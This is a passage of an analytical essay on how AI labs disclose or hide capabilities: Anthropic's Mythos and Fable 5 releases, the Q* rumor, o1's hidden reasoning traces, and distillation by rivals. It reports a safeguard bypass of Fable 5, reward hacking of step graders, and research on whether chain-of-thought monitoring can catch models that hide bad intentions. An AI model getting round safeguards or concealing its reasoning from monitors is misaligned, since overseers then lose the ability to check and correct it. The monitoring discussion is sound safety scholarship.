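The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move." In May he had argued in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a smaller, cheaper model also matched Mythos if the user gave it more guidance. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) then rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust.

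The best evidence for his view comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Yet he had said before the announcement that many AI-assisted reports were really good and that he spent hours a day on them.

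Epoch AI's analysis suggests that Schneier was partly right. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos may not explain the whole increase, because the partners were also spending much more on searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was better at discovery mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

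The skeptics have a much weaker case on exploits, which were the main reason Anthropic gave for the restriction. Epoch AI found a clear jump in that area and concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Schneier's objections concern discovery, so they don't show that a general release in April would have been safe.

Willison, who had no access to Mythos, believed the danger was real, though he said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. He pointed to independent experts such as Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious nonsense to real findings within about a month. Those reports came from models already in use, so they are better evidence for Willison's alarm about AI than for the claim that Mythos was unique. He thought his own lack of access was a reasonable trade-off for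 giving trusted teams extra time.

Anthropic could have gotten the repairs without the publicity by telling only its partners, but the secret would have been hard to keep. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each organization has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 61 percent for 50 organizations and only 13 percent for 200, about the number after the June expansion. The repairs would also have been a clue, because Firefox users would almost certainly have noticed a sudden tenfold rise in security fixes. Going public also reached defenders outside the program. Anthropic reported that the announcement had led many organizations to start checking their own code with public models, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. A secret program could have reached only a tiny fraction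 of them.

### General release and the government's reaction

Risky Bulletin reported in May that governments, intelligence agencies and banks were asking Anthropic for access. President Trump nearly signed an executive order on AI security that month, but the White House held back after the industry lobbied against it. On June 2 he issued an order that, among other things, set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies handle software flaws. Anthropic says it had worked closely with officials on the approach since about two weeks after it announced Mythos. The government's response seems unlikely if Anthropic had kept the model secret, although GPT-5.5 would have given officials some reason to act a few weeks later.

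Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems checked for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. When they detected one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, available only to Glasswing partners, was the same model with some of these safeguards removed.

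Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The change was more abrupt than that, because Anthropic wrote on June 2 that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed and released Fable 5 a week later. It said it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts had produced no general way around the safeguards. However, the UK institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

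Three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers' method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

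The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models, a voluntary commitment rather than a legal duty to report.

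If Anthropic's tests were right, the government shut down a product used around the world over something that much weaker models could do. But Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class could cause severe harm without strong safeguards, and officials who believed it had reason to worry when someone got past the safeguards. GPT-5.5, which had similar test results but a less dramatic launch, stayed on sale throughout. Other developers may conclude that publicizing a dangerous capability invites restrictions that quieter competitors avoid.

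Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. In November 2026 it sold Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it had vetted for security work or biological research.

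## The Q* rumor of November 2023

Anthropic followed the Mythos leak with a full announcement. OpenAI made no comparable announcement about Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that the public learned about from anonymous sources in November 2023. Rivals learned the project's name, one modest example of what the system could do, and that some people inside OpenAI were excited. They were therefore in nearly the same position as Wiener's scientist, who knows only that a problem has an answer.

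### What Reuters reported

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, and gave almost no reasons. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back by the night of November 21. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two anonymous sources who said that several researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning that a powerful discovery could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter one of many grievances behind the board's decision.

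One source also said that Q*, a new model, could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing resources, and that this made researchers very optimistic about its future. Some at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. Reuters had not seen the letter, got no reply from the people who wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do.

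The Information, a technology news site, reported the breakthrough the same day and said that Q* could solve math problems it had not seen before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, The Information named Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the researchers behind Q*, which built on work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. A demonstration had reportedly circulated inside OpenAI for weeks.

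Grade-school math was an odd reason for alarm. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, already solved about 92 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of such math, according to figures collected in the paper *Q\** (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024). If Q* was a breakthrough, the advance must have been in how it reached its answers or how quickly it was improving, and the reports covered neither.

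### What OpenAI confirmed and what its board denied

The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023) soon cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no role in the firing. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* also reported that the board never received a letter or any other formal communication about Q*. Researchers could still have written a letter that never reached the board.

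Reuters changed its own account too. In an earlier version of the story, by Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), a source said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees about Q* and a letter to the board. OpenAI responded that Murati had only told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. The later version included this response and attributed the acknowledgment of Q* and the letter to an internal message. Reuters also toned down its description of a speech Altman gave the day before he was fired, first writing that he believed AGI was in sight and later that he believed "major advances" were.

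When The Verge asked Altman about Q* after his return, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and would not say more. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q\* project* took this as indirect confirmation, since he could have denied the story. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's firing.

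| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Altman confirmed it indirectly |
| OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team working on better reasoning | Multiple sources confirmed it to Reuters |
| The board received a letter about Q* | Sources of The Verge and Platformer denied it |
| Q* contributed to Altman's firing | The Verge's source denied it, and the WilmerHale findings point the same way |
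| Researchers wrote such a letter | Unsettled, since Reuters never saw a copy |
| Q* was a major breakthrough | Unsettled, since no outsider could test it |

### Guessing the method from the name

Researchers started guessing how Q* worked within hours, mostly by taking its name apart. The guesses combined four existing ideas.

- **Q-learning** is a form of reinforcement learning in which a system estimates how much reward it can expect after each possible action. The estimate is called a Q-value, and Q* is the textbook symbol for the Q-value under the best possible choices from then on.
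- **A\* search**, published in 1968, finds the shortest route through a network. It always extends the route with the lowest total of distance already covered and estimated distance remaining.
- **Tree search over reasoning steps** has a language model write several possible next steps, follow the promising ones and back up when one fails. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a version called Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many ways the game could continue.
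- **Process reward models** grade each step of a solution, where an ordinary grader scores only the finished answer.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first proposed a vague mixture of Q-learning and A\*, which he labeled a tin-hat theory. Two days after the Reuters story, he offered a more detailed guess in *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023). OpenAI's model would write trees of reasoning steps, a process reward model would score each step, and OpenAI would then train the model on the results. The "vast computing resources" would be used to have AI do the scoring, a job people had done before. He thought this was a much smaller leap than the excitement suggested. He rejected the simpler reading, that Q\* was just the textbook symbol, as too silly for a real leak.

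Others made similar guesses. In Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee guessed that OpenAI was combining a language model with AlphaGo-style search, and ideally training the combination by reinforcement learning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q\* was probably an attempt at planning. He noted that OpenAI had recently hired Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy.

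Some people objected to this guessing. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I strong-downvoted*, one commenter argued that a group that makes a breakthrough on the way to AGI should get as much time as possible to work on safety before dozens of others try the same thing. Outsiders should therefore be reluctant to fill in the gaps in a leak. The commenter doubted that Q* was such a breakthrough but wanted to discourage the habit. They later regretted complaining because the guessing was too widespread for one complaint to stop.

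Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the news would not help rivals much, comparing it to hearing that someone else has won the lottery, which "doesn't help you win the lottery yourself." Everyone already expected some kind of self-play or search to work with language models, the commenter argued, and people had struggled for years to make it work. The commenter thought the valuable secret was the details that keep training from stalling or going off course.

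This is nearly the opposite of Wiener's claim, but both can be true if they apply to different rivals. Wiener's codebreaker does not know whether there is a message, whereas AI researchers in 2023 mostly believed that there was something to find.

### Research that began before the rumor

All four ideas were public before November 22, 2023, and researchers had already started to combine them with language models.

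| Date | Publication or statement |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI had a language model write 100 solutions to a grade-school problem and a second model choose the best |
| November 2022 | DeepMind compared grading every step of a solution with grading only the final answer |
| May 2023 | OpenAI trained a step grader on 800,000 human judgments, and researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published Tree of Thoughts, a method for searching over reasoning steps |
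| June 2023 | Brown announced that he would try to make the self-play and reasoning methods from his game programs general |
| September 2023 | Feng and colleagues used AlphaGo-style tree search both to guide and to train language models |
| October 2023 | Zhuang and colleagues applied A* search to language models that plan how to use software tools |

Google DeepMind, the most obvious rival, did not need the rumor to consider combining language models with search. Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief scientist, said in an October 2023 interview that really creative problem-solving would require language models to search through possible answers, as AlphaGo had. The company was already trying to bring AlphaGo-style methods to Gemini, its coming language model. A forum post from the week of the rumor, *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, quotes the computer scientist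 Mark Riedl as saying that academics had been exploring these ideas for a while and had published "a ton of papers" in the previous six months.

In the earlier entry calculation, a rumor had its largest effect on a rival that doubted the method would work. A laboratory already 80 percent confident that some such method worked would have changed its estimate much less. If the rumor was twice as likely to circulate when the method worked as when it didn't, the laboratory's odds would rise from four to one to eight to one, or from 80 to about 89 percent. That increase is unlikely to change its decision about whether to enter.

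### Two papers called Q*

Two research papers from 2024 have Q* in their titles, but a title is weak evidence that the rumor prompted the work.

In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They proved that the scores such a model assigns to each possible next token can be read as Q-values for some reward. Q* has its textbook meaning here, and *r* is the usual symbol for reward. The title may be a joke about the news, but the paper would have used the symbol anyway. Its introduction does not mention OpenAI's project. Rafailov and other colleagues had published the training method in May 2023, six months before the rumor, so this paper continued an existing line of work.

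The other paper, by Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is much closer to what people thought OpenAI had built. It treats a math problem as a route-finding problem, in which each place is a partly written solution and each move adds a step. The program always extends the partial solution *s* with the highest value of

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + λ*h*(*s*).

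Here *g* combines the grades of the steps so far, *h* is the estimated Q-value of the best next step, and λ sets how much the estimate counts. This is A* search that uses Q-values to estimate the value of the remaining steps. On the grade-school test, a process reward model supplied the grades, so the method combined all four ideas in the public guesses.

To learn the Q-values, Wang and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution many times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. They compared the search with a simpler method, which generates several complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score. On grade-school problems, a small model that scored 65.2 percent by itself reached 74.5 percent with the simpler method and 80.8 percent with the search. On harder competition problems, where they started from a better model, the scores were 50.8,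 54.3 and 55.4 percent, so the search added only about one point over the simpler method.

Wang and colleagues' Q* paper, which appeared seven months after the rumor, is the best candidate for research that the rumor inspired. It has the same name and uses the combination that Lambert had first proposed. But Wang and colleagues never mention OpenAI's project, and they cite tree-search papers from May to October 2023 as their predecessors. The name is not conclusive either, because an earlier paper had already called a mixture of A* and Q-learning "Q* search," as a LessWrong commenter pointed out when people were speculating about the rumor. Skywork later used its Q* method in a family of reasoning models released after OpenAI's o1.

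Researchers' own accounts are more informative about how the rumor influenced interpretation. When o1 came out in September 2024, Lambert based his first explanation of it on his Q* hypothesis. Sasha Rush, a computer science professor who gave a widely watched lecture on how o1 might work, listed "rumors from social media" among the sources in his slides, *o1 tutorial*. But both were trying to understand a finished product, and neither said that the rumor had led a laboratory to start or drop a project.

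### Whether the rumor misled people

Rush considered four explanations for o1: guessing and checking answers, grading each step, AlphaGo-style search, and learning to correct mistakes. The Q* reconstructions had favored step grading and search. In December 2024, Lambert argued for the other two in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in Interconnects. In his view, o1 writes one long chain of thought and has no separate program that explores branches. He argued that OpenAI trained it mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and that the model learned to notice errors and try again.

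Lambert's title suggests that OpenAI misled people on purpose, and he complained of "smoke and mirrors," but the evidence for deliberate deception is thin. One reader replied that OpenAI had plainly called o1 a model, not a system, and that its published sample reasoning showed a single line of thought. The reader had therefore doubted the search theory until Lambert's early posts made it seem very possible. In this small case, an expert's reconstruction that began with the rumor led the reader away from a better interpretation of OpenAI's own announcement.

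In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek provided stronger evidence against the favored approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a model that did about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks. The paper's section on unsuccessful attempts reported that DeepSeek's researchers had tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI research projects developed, summarizes why they abandoned both.

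Step grading failed for practical reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. If another AI model does the grading, the model in training learns to get high grades without reasoning well, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek had trouble applying tree search to language models. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but then the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needs a second model to score how promising each branch is. DeepSeek found that model hard to train, so the main model could not keep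 improving through search.

DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check whether the final answer was right and in the required format. The reward did not depend on whether the individual steps looked good.

If other companies followed the reconstructions for longer than DeepSeek did, the rumor could have cost them money. In the earlier example, a rival facing four equally likely approaches expected $75 million from a $100 million program on any one of them, so it did not enter. Suppose a rumor convinces it that step grading and tree search each have a 40 percent chance of being the right approach, and the other two only 10 percent each. A tree-search program then appears to be worth 0.4 × $300 million, or $120 million, so the rival enters. If the right approach was to reward correct final answers, the rival would have spent $100 million on the wrong one, and the leak would have lengthened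 OpenAI's lead.

There is no evidence that this happened to DeepSeek. Its researchers do not attribute their failed attempts to the rumor, and they had good reason to try both techniques without it. In December 2023, weeks after the Reuters story, several people who also worked on DeepSeek's math models published *Math-Shepherd*, a method for training step graders without human labels. They had probably started the work before the story appeared.

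DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that their failures with step grading and tree search did not prove that the techniques could not work. Microsoft's *rStar-Math*, published the same month, used tree search and a model that learned to prefer better steps. It raised a small model's score on competition math from 58.8 to 90 percent, 4.5 points above an early version of o1. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* brought tree search back into training that rewards verifiably correct answers. Both projects used far smaller models than DeepSeek's, so they don't show that the techniques would have worked at DeepSeek's scale.

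The public guesses may also have been right about Q* and wrong only about o1. OpenAI may have used step grading or tree search in 2023 and abandoned it later, as DeepSeek did. The leak would then have given rivals an accurate picture of an approach that OpenAI was about to drop.

### Why the effect on rivals is hard to measure

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how Q* relates to its later models. The introduction to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes the training only in general terms and does not mention Q*. Press reports in 2024 said that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and that o1 came out of it. Altman still would not discuss Q* when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked about it that year, according to Futurism's *Star F\*ckers*.

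If the press reports are right, rivals had about ten months' notice of o1, and none released a comparable general-purpose reasoning model in that time. By early December 2024, less than three months after o1's release, Lambert could list similar models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and others. Rivals apparently responded more to a product that people could test, together with OpenAI's description of the general method, than to the rumor.

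But those models may have taken a year to develop, so some of the work could have begun soon after the rumor. Tree of Thoughts, OpenAI's paper on step grading, and Brown's public announcement had all come out in the six months before the rumor, and any of them could also have prompted the work. If a research team started in December 2023, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rumor or one of these had persuaded it.

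The rumor also gave rivals no precise goal. Public models could already do grade-school math, so a team trying to match Q* in 2023 could not have known when it had succeeded. By contrast, the September 2026 rumor that set off a successful effort concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, which has an exact mathematical statement.

The rumor's most plausible effect was on spending. Google DeepMind or DeepSeek may have moved people and computing power to reasoning research after November 2023, much as Stalin expanded his existing bomb project after Hiroshima. Checking this would require their internal budgets from before and after the story, which neither company has published.

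## OpenAI's o1 and its hidden reasoning

On September 12, 2024, about ten months after the Q* rumor, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. ChatGPT users and selected outside developers could try it the same day but could not read its raw reasoning traces. OpenAI was selling the capability while hiding part of its method, and a rival with access could ask the model as many questions as it was willing to pay for. By late January 2025, two Chinese companies had models that matched o1's September scores on several math and programming tests.

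### Why OpenAI hid the traces

OpenAI's explanation was mostly about monitoring. A trace might reveal, for example, that a model is trying to manipulate the user, but only if the model writes its reasoning freely. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the model to make its traces follow content rules or please customers, since it might learn to write harmless-looking traces without behaving any better. Without that training, traces can contain things a company would not want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid them.

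OpenAI did not elaborate on its other reasons, user experience and competitive advantage. It admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages, which it tried to make up for by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It also showed users a summary of the trace.

The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI left the traces untrained, but it is a weaker reason for hiding them from everyone. Researchers studying how o1 reasons would not mind messy or offensive text, and OpenAI could have shown them the traces without training on their reactions. The competitive reason applies fully even to researchers, because a trace that is informative to them is just as informative to a rival.

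### What a buyer could still see

OpenAI published o1's test scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult exam for high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. Rivals could see from these scores how large the advance was, and that o1 often solved a problem on some attempts but not others.

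The two curves OpenAI published were probably more useful to rivals. They plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power used for training and for thinking. Both rose smoothly on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. OpenAI did not give the absolute amounts, but rivals could still learn from the curves that the result was repeatable and that a bigger budget would buy better results. In the entry calculation, this raises both the expected payoff and the belief that the approach works.

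Buyers could also measure how long o1 took and how much it wrote. OpenAI charged developers for the hidden reasoning tokens, which Willison found frustrating. If o1 writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer pays for 5,000 tokens and can read a tenth of them. But a rival can send o1 problems of increasing difficulty and learn from the bills how much more reasoning it does on the hard ones.

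Finally, OpenAI published a few complete traces as examples.

### What a university team learned from eight traces

A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started trying to reproduce o1 on the day of its release and reported its progress on October 8 in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper's introduction describes almost exactly the situation that Wiener had in mind. The group knew that o1 existed and what OpenAI claimed it could do, but the model's implementation, training data "and even its complete outputs" were a mystery to them. They did not expect to match o1 and wanted to save other researchers some trial and error.

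The researchers first counted tokens, lines and recurring words in eight of OpenAI's published examples. Harder problems had longer traces. Words such as "if" and "consider" often marked points where the model weighed several possibilities, while "wait" and "alternatively" marked points where it reconsidered. Two doctoral students in mathematics also went through o1's reasoning on math problems and mapped its structure.

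Qin and colleagues concluded that a model should learn from the whole search for a solution, including wrong turns and corrections, where ordinary training shows it only a clean path to the answer. They considered four ways to produce such examples:

- searching a tree of reasoning steps, with a second model grading each step
- letting the model choose at each point whether to continue, back up, reflect or stop
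- having one model reason while another criticizes it
- asking people to write down everything they think while solving a problem

After training on only 327 examples, a small model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a standard set of 500 competition problems when the examples showed whole searches than when they showed clean solutions. One of its published answers shows its new habit of checking and correcting its work. While solving for two unknown numbers in a product of polynomials, the model made an arithmetic slip and got −3.5 for one of them. It checked this against the original equation, wrongly accepted one mismatch, caught the next, wrote "Wait a second," and corrected the number to −3.

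Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most important part of o1, but admitted they lacked the evidence to confirm their explanation of how it worked. Their main effort used step grading and reasoning trees, techniques that the Q* reconstructions had favored and DeepSeek later abandoned. They could see from the eight traces what a trained model does, but they had to guess how OpenAI had trained it.

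### Copying a model through its reasoning

A rival with access to many traces would not need to guess, because it could use distillation. The process is simple:

1. The rival collects thousands of problems, preferably ones whose answers it can check.
2. It sends each problem to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the trace and the answer.
3. It discards attempts that are unreadable or end in a wrong answer.
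4. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest. At each point in the text the student predicts the next token, and the training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable.

The student learns to imitate the teacher's habits, such as checking a result or starting over, along with its conclusions.

Hiding the traces should slow distillation considerably, because answers alone give the rival much less to train on. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), and the rival could have looked it up in an answer key. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives the student model 5,000 predictions to learn from and shows it a route to the answer.

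Hiding the reasoning did not stop distillation, however. In November 2024, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* reported that the replication project had surpassed o1-preview, the early version, on the AIME "through simple distillation." The researchers had trained a model on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained through o1's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The API did not return raw reasoning traces, so the solutions must have come from o1's visible answers. OpenAI may have made this easier by training o1 to repeat the useful parts of its reasoning in those answers.

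A student model can do well on one math exam without matching its teacher on other tasks. The paper also raised the problem of telling a real replication from a copy. It proposed a 100-point checklist of yes-or-no questions about how openly a team documents its work, including the format and distribution of its data.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. Its most important experiment was an earlier model, R1-Zero, which it trained without a teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero started from a general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and learned to reason by trial and reward. The researchers skipped the usual step of showing it worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover.

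For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and DeepSeek's simple rules scored each one. The training then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the other attempts on the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its value is about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem gets more weight. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal.

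R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also became much longer without any instruction to write more. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often, which Qin and colleagues had identified in o1's traces as a sign of self-correction. R1-Zero learned this from rewards for correct answers, without o1's traces to imitate.

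R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on several thousand example traces, then applied more reinforcement learning and further training on other tasks. DeepSeek distilled most of the reasoning in the examples from its own model, R1-Zero. It kept traces that led to correct answers, and then people and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more natural style.

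R1's development also gives a rough idea of how much traces help. Training on a few thousand of them, before any reinforcement learning, raised the model's AIME score from V3-Base's 15.6 percent to 59 percent. That was about 70 percent of the improvement that R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts to achieve. If OpenAI had shown o1's traces, a rival might have made much of the same improvement with similarly little training. But DeepSeek had selected and polished the examples for its own model, and a rival using another developer's traces might have gained less.

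Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and also relied on reinforcement learning without tree search or step grading. It then used what it had learned from long reasoning to improve a version that answers more briefly, which scored 60.8 on the AIME. GPT-4o had scored 9.3 when OpenAI tested it with one attempt per problem.

| Test | o1, September 2024 | R1-Zero | R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
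| AIME 2024, percent correct | 74.4 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH competition problems, percent correct | 94.8 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 89 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 94 |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. R1 also scored lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 71.5 percent to o1's 77.3. DeepSeek and Moonshot had caught up with o1, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December.

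DeepSeek's researchers said little about how o1 had influenced them. In their original January 2025 paper, they credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. OpenAI had announced this the previous September, along with its use of large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek already had a suitable training method, the comparison of attempts described above, which its researchers had published in early 2024. o1's most likely effect was therefore to persuade DeepSeek that this kind of training was worth doing on a much larger scale.

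OpenAI announced o1's results and the direction behind them together, so we can't infer from the four months how much rivals would have gained from knowing only that o1 existed. But the four months do show that hiding the rest gave little protection against a capable rival that had the direction, a public target and most of the necessary tools.

### The accusation of copying

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Its terms of service forbid using outputs to develop competing models.

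In an appendix to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers wrote that they had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. They denied deliberately including such text in the final phase of this training.

This is DeepSeek's own account, and it concerns only the base model. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some of the non-reasoning examples it had used to turn V3-Base into a chatbot, and it does not say in the passage where those examples came from. OpenAI's accusation could therefore be partly true even if the appendix is accurate.

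Even so, copied answers would not explain R1-Zero's improvement. V3-Base had already been trained on whatever OpenAI text those web pages contained when it scored 15.6 percent on the AIME, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised the score to 77.9 percent. The earlier training may have made the reinforcement learning easier. DeepSeek's researchers thought the large amount of reasoning in the data helped the model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. But o1's raw traces can have supplied very little of that reasoning, because OpenAI had published only a handful of them.

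### Summaries and distillation after R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek let users read R1's traces and published its weights, along with several smaller models distilled from R1. Any developer could then train on the traces of a free model roughly as good as o1. Hiding o1's own traces protected little after that, although the traces of newer and better models were still worth hiding.

During 2025 the largest American developers settled on showing users summaries of their models' reasoning. In February OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries, while Anthropic let users read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May Anthropic started summarizing the longer reasoning traces of its next models, and Google replaced the raw traces of its Gemini models with summaries. DeepSeek continued to show its traces.

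The dispute over distillation continued despite the use of summaries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, in some of its prompts, asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a completed answer. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can still learn from it.

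These are a competitor's accusations, but Anthropic evidently did not think hiding reasoning traces was enough protection, since it also built the distillation checks into Claude Fable 5. A company that sells answers to hard questions has to give customers good answers, so it can only try to recognize the customers who are collecting them to train a rival model.

### Who can still check the reasoning

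When a developer hides the traces, customers have a harder time diagnosing mistakes. If o1 gives a wrong answer to a legal or engineering question, a lawyer or engineer cannot search the trace for the mistaken step. The summary may leave that step out, and the customer cannot check it against the original. A programmer whose instructions produce bad results cannot see where the model misunderstood them. Outside researchers studying whether models plan to deceive people also have to rely on summaries, on the examples a developer chooses to publish, or on models such as R1 that show their reasoning.

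Hiding reasoning traces from the public doesn't make a model harder for its developer to monitor, because the developer can still read them all. OpenAI argued that hiding the traces would make monitoring easier by removing the pressure to tidy them up.

DeepSeek's experience partly supports this argument. Its researchers rewrote R1-Zero's traces in the first person because users found that more engaging, but warned that the lifelike style could lead users to trust the model too much. They rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. When they trained R1 to avoid harmful content, they graded its reasoning as well as its final answer. OpenAI had decided against grading reasoning in this way because it could teach a model to hide bad intentions. R1's public traces may therefore have been a less reliable guide to the model's behavior than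 o1's hidden ones.

It is now unclear whether readable traces will remain useful to anyone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described them as a valuable but possibly fragile way to catch models that intend to misbehave. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect how well traces can be monitored. In September 2026, some safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model reasoned less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the paper Pachocki co-wrote had asked developers to report this kind of change.

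OpenAI has since published evidence on why this happens. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their traces contain. Better initial training on text and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers called both abilities imperfect indicators, but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

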